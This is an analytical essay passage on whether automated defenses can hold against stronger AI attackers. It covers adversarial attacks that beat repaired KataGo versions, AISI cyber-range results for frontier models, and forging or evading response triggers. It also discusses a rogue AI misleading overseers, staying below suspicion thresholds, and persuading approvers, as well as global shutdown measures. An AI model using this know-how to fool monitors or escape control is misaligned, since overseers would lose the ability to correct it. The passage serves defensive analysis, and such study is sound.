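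| Attacker finds | Company finds and fixes | Usable flaws, independent searches | Usable flaws, better searcher finds everything the other finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| 99% | 99% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 36 | 20 |
| 99% | 20% | 158 | 158 |

With independent searches, the attacker in the first three rows gains at first as both sides improve, then loses. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe describe this pattern in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They argue that added investment by both sides can favor the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels, and one of their examples is the search for software flaws. The defender eventually wins because the flaws run out. A company that keeps installing new software keeps adding flaws, so it may never reach that point.

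The table also shows where greater skill stops helping an attacker. If the company fixes 90% of the flaws, an attacker that finds 90% has 18 to use, and one that finds every flaw has 20. Those two extra flaws can still matter if a single successful attack would be a disaster. An attacker that already has all 20 can gain more only from kinds of flaws the company hasn't thought of.

### What happened to the repaired Go programs

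Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried something close to private testing on KataGo, the strongest program for the board game Go that anyone can download. They trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This attacker could ask the copy how it would respond to any position but couldn't look inside it.

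The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer then added ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried two further repairs. One was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new trick and the defender trained against it. The other was a Go program built on a transformer, a different type of neural network. These are the attackers' win rates:

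| Repair | Attack before the repair | Same attack after the repair | New or retrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule against passing too early | 99.9% | 0 of 1,000 games | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 97% | 0 of 50 games | 47% |
| More training on ring positions | 97% | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 97% | a few percent | 90% |
| Different type of neural network | 97% | 2.5% | 78% |

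The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the programs looked ahead by different amounts. Looking further ahead helped the defender, but after the nine rounds the final attacker still won 42% of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions before each move, far more than the defender needs to beat any human.

The nine rounds are the best test here of how well a defender can respond. They made the program resist the attacks found in testing, but it still lost to a variant that human players can hardly tell apart from the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games against a defender that examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096. Testing therefore made attacks harder to find but did not eliminate them, and the weaker side found flaws that the stronger side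 had missed. These results seem to fit a model of independent searches much better than one in which the stronger searcher finds everything.

Several things carry over to defenses that use trained models to judge what they see:

- Being very good on average didn't make KataGo safe from an opponent that looked only for its mistakes. Lohn makes a similar point about AI in general, which has historically become easier to deceive as it became more complex.
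- The attacker moved last. It trained against a finished defender that couldn't change, just as an attacker can study a product that thousands of companies have already installed.
- Secrecy helps, but only partly. Without any access to them during training, the ring attack won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs.

A company can test a simple triggerable defense more thoroughly than a Go program. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, while a rule that disconnects a laptop when its copying score exceeds 50 has 101 possible whole-number scores, all of which the company can test. Tricking the rule also does less damage if it has a response cap, because it disconnects only a few laptops, whereas a tricked Go program loses the whole game. A defense can also refer doubtful cases to a person, which the Go program KataGo can't do in the middle of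 a game.

The first row of the table matters most for response rules. Wang and colleagues' first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing, which ended the game early. They then added a rule forbidding KataGo to pass until a pass can no longer change the result. The next attacker beat KataGo with rings but never by the old trick. The rule hardly weakened KataGo, which won 461 of 1,000 games against the version without it. A fixed limit eliminated one kind of failure, while training only made failures rarer. This favors response caps and lists of permitted actions over a model trained to recognize forged triggers.

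Tseng and colleagues also found that, over their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. A company can therefore repair its rule fairly quickly after an attacker uses a new trick, but only if it survives that first use.

### An attacker somewhat ahead

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether defenders could survive being six months behind. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives one way to convert a lead in months into a difference in ability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. At the 4.7-month rate, an attacker six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long, and one a year ahead about 5.9 times as long. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then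 did substantially better than either trend predicted.

A lead of that size may be enough to turn failure into success, because an intrusion works only if every step does. AISI tests this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In "Cooling Tower", the target is an industrial control system.

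| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 runs | never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22, a modest increase, and finished three times in ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* later reported an even larger jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network.

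None of this measures how an automatic response affects such an attacker. AISI says its April ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and that models were not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the same network had no active defenses when GPT-5.5 completed it. AISI plans ranges with monitoring, detection software and real-time incident response. The NCSC has cautioned that the Astra results don't settle the question either.

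The closest test with an automatic response switched on happened by accident. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automatic attacker in their experiments. They left Defender's automatic response at its default setting, full automation. In early trials, alerts from previous runs piled up until Defender rated the machines as high risk. It then isolated machines, restricted user accounts and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal passwords and move between machines. Several attacks in a row produced almost nothing.

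This is good evidence that a commercial response can stop an autonomous attacker. However, the attacker was repeating itself on machines that already had Defender alerts, and Prinos and Brush had to clear those alerts between later runs for NodeZero to work at all. Their account also suggests how an attacker could prepare a forgery. If old alerts make Defender quicker to isolate a machine, the attacker could set off minor alerts on a harmless machine for a week and then need only a little more suspicious activity to get it isolated.

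No published experiment seems to vary both the attacker's capability and the automatic response. Varying both would show whether stronger attackers gain from the response being on. The number of runs needed doesn't look prohibitive. Testing seven models against a network, ten times each with the response on and ten with it off, would take 140 runs. AISI has already tested seven models in 122 runs in a single exercise that compared two ranges.

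Until someone does this, the effect of a modest lead can only be estimated by reasoning. Evasion and speed probably improve fastest, because each additional step the attacker can complete quietly or quickly may be the last one it needs. Private testing also protects the company less. In the table of 200 flaws, if the company finds 80%, the attacker finds 90%, and the searches are independent, the attacker is left with 36 flaws it can use. The gain from forged triggers grows only until they reach the response cap.

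A defender with a weaker model can partly compensate by spending more. AISI found that Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (units of text), so a weaker model with a larger budget may match a stronger one with a smaller budget. Lohn adds that an intruder inside a network has to run its AI on the victim's machines or exchange data with computers elsewhere, and either can reveal the intruder. The defender can run the largest model it can afford, next to the data.

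Leads between top developers can also be short. GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview within weeks on "The Last Ones", and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites skeptics who point to similar parity on other hacking tests. But a defender's lead or lag depends on the system it has installed. Microsoft recommends running new Defender policies for 30 days without blocking anything, to find false alarms first, and attackers have no such delay.

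### An attacker far ahead

Against an attacker far beyond any defender, most of the advantages that earlier sections described stop growing, as long as certain conditions hold:

| Advantage | Most the attacker can gain | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The response stops nothing, and the owner still pays for false alarms | The owner hasn't dropped other protections |
| Forged triggers | The cap multiplied by the worst damage one response can do | The attacker can't change the cap |
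| Prediction and probing | Complete knowledge of the rule and its probabilities | The attacker can't see the random draw |
| Speed | The attack ends before any response | Nothing forces the attacker to wait |
| Misleading the people in charge | No known limit | None |

The last row is the most worrying, because people decide whether to keep a response by looking at its record. Suppose an attacker uses up the weekly cap of 20 responses by staging five fake attacks that look real and forging 15 triggers that look like false alarms. The company's records show five attacks stopped, worth 50 units, and 15 needless responses that lost 7.5, for a gain of 42.5 units that week. In fact, the response stopped no attacks and lost 10 units. A less skilled attacker would have made the response look bad, and the company would have switched it off, but this one can keep it running for years.

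The damage is still at most 520 units a year, about half of what the 100 attacks in the hypothetical year would do if unstopped. A milder response that does 0.1 units of damage each time would lower that maximum to 104. For a company with a firm cap, the main danger from an attacker this capable is the attacks themselves.

At the highest level of AI progress Lohn considers, AI surpasses the best human experts but still faces hard limits. It can't guess a random password faster than its computers allow, break software proven secure unless one of the proof's assumptions fails, or copy data faster than the connection carries it. If a database holds 240 gigabytes and its only link to the outside carries one megabit a second, copying everything takes about 22 days. This bandwidth limit has no trigger for an attacker to evade or forge. But it does little to protect small secrets, because a password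 gets through the same link almost instantly.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that safeguards based on the limits set by computation, information theory and physics could hold off even a superintelligent AI well enough to be useful. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan gets stronger, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals, switch to encryption that should resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once, which no amount of computing can break. Each layer increases the resources an attack needs and the chance that it is noticed, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't claim that the whole arrangement is unbreakable.

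Critics reply that human attackers have already beaten several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware reached Iranian uranium centrifuges that had no internet connection. Critics add that a shielded room doesn't help if the AI persuades the person with the key to open it. They also doubt that anyone could protect all the world's weapons, water and power systems in time, especially if AI improves quickly.

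Stuxnet is a weak objection because the plant's isolation was incomplete. People carried data in, so the attack didn't have to overcome any physical limit. Persuasion is a stronger objection. Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose requiring several people to approve an important action together. If an AI has an independent 20% chance of persuading each of three people, it persuades all three 0.8% of the time, but this rises to 73% if each chance is 90%.

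Physical limits could also protect the response cap from an intruder with administrator rights. A switch that needs an hour to recharge can disconnect a network at most 24 times a day, whatever commands the software sends. This limits the worst case for a response that acts on the owner's own equipment, but it doesn't help stop the rogue AI.

### Whether good AI can hold the balance

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated a general version of the optimists' hope in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources and similarly capable AI could do something equivalent. Misaligned systems that start with 1% of the world's resources should then end up with roughly 1% of the influence. Christiano discusses ways the assumption could fail, including AI that manipulates people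 and threats to people's physical safety.

Triggerable defenses look like another exception to strategy-stealing. An attacker can exploit a defender's automatic rules, so strategy-stealing requires that the defender can also exploit automatic rules the attacker uses. A rogue AI might have some, such as starting a new copy whenever one stops answering. A defender could then stop a copy and watch where the next one appears. But a rogue AI needs such rules much less than a defender does, because each copy can assess its own situation and act immediately.

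This exception shrinks if people let their own AI systems judge cases too, but Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, doubts that people will trust them enough. He also expects good AI to struggle because attacking is easier than defending and defenders have limited resources. He doesn't think better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options are extreme, such as preventing anyone from building highly capable AI, building a huge defense system after a catastrophe, or relying on a friendly AI that people can't correct or shut down.

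An AI that nobody can correct would be the most extreme form of pre-delegated response. An attacker couldn't trick its owners into switching it off, but they couldn't switch it off after a mistake either, so they would lose both the cap and the review. The case for such an AI has to rest entirely on its judgment, and the Go results are a reason to worry about that judgment even when it is superhuman on average.

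Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a different problem under Kokotajlo's repost of Buterin's essay. He writes that people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead should explain why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots can encourage. His point is that defenders may have access to a system as capable as the attacker's and still not use it, because nobody pays for the defense until the harm is obvious. AISI's tests give this some support, since the same models that found the flaw in its platform could have found it for an attacker.

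Lohn collects nine arguments that hacking favors the defender and nine that it favors the attacker, and asks how AI would change each, but he gives no single verdict. Three of the arguments bear directly on response rules. Defenders control the design of their networks, so they can slow down dangerous actions such as mass encryption. They also outnumber attackers and can share what they learn. But they need their systems to keep running, which limits how often a response may misfire. Lohn also warns that if an attacker can trick a defensive AI, the AI's changes to the network could do more harm than good.

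These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different gaps in capability between attacker and defender. Christiano's assumption covers rivals with similar capabilities, and Buterin grants that his optimism fails if one actor gets very far ahead. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe what happens as both sides invest more. The optimists have a fair case when the two sides are nearly equal, although the Go results suggest that a defender can match or exceed the attacker's ability and still have exploitable weaknesses. If the attacker is far ahead, the defender is left with only the defenses that don't depend on outthinking it.

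### Emergency measures for the whole world

If a rogue AI spreads across many countries, isolating one company's machines won't stop it. In a November 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer examines three much larger responses: shutting down the internet, setting off nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics, and releasing an AI built to hunt the rogue AI.

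The earlier accounting needs one change here. A needless laptop disconnection does harm, but a correct one hardly matters, since the machine was infected anyway. These measures harm everyone even when the threat is real. If d is the damage whenever people use the measure, q the chance that it works and h the harm the rogue AI would otherwise do, acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the threat is real satisfies

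p > d / (q × h)

The following numbers are invented:

| Measure | Damage whenever used | Chance that it works | Certainty needed if the rogue AI would do 1,000 units of harm | Certainty needed if it would do 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet shutdown | 100 | 40% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 600 | 50% | no certainty is enough | 12% |
| Hunting AI | 20 | 20% | 10% | 1% |

When the stakes are high enough, even a small chance that the threat is real justifies a drastic measure. This makes the measure easy to trigger with false evidence. If a government's rule is to shut down the internet at a 2.5% chance of catastrophe, an attacker only has to convince it that the chance is that high. If leaders acted every time they thought the chance was exactly 2.5%, 39 of every 40 shutdowns would be needless, and they would probably stop following the rule after the first few. A rogue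 AI that knew the rule could also stay quiet enough to keep their suspicion below 2.5%.

The chance that a measure works is probably the hardest number to estimate. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks, so shutting it down would require many operators to cooperate. Copies of the AI could keep running on disconnected machines and resume the attack when the connection returned, unless somebody found them first. The shutdown would also cut the defenders' communications. An electromagnetic pulse would leave shielded equipment working and could disable hospitals and power grids for months.

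The table's damage figure for the hunting AI is low only because it leaves out the chance that the hunter itself gets out of control. To find the rogue AI, the hunter would have to enter other people's computers without permission and spread as the rogue AI does. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an enemy captures it or that it turns out to be misaligned, and that it then does as much harm as the system it hunts. With a harm of 1,000 units, this adds 50 units of expected damage, and the certainty needed to justify using the hunter rises from 10% to 35%. With a harm of 10,000, it adds 500 units, and the certainty needed rises from 1% to 26%. High stakes no longer make this measure easy to justify, because they also increase the harm done by a hunter that goes wrong.

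Briefly pausing particular machines may be a better measure. A highly capable AI probably needs large computers, so governments could agree with the owners of the biggest data centers to pause some of them for a few hours. A needless pause would cost money and delay work, but the owners could restart the machines, and a forger would gain much less from a pause than from a global shutdown. This makes it the most plausible of these measures to authorize in advance, though it would work only before the AI had copied itself to computers outside the agreement.
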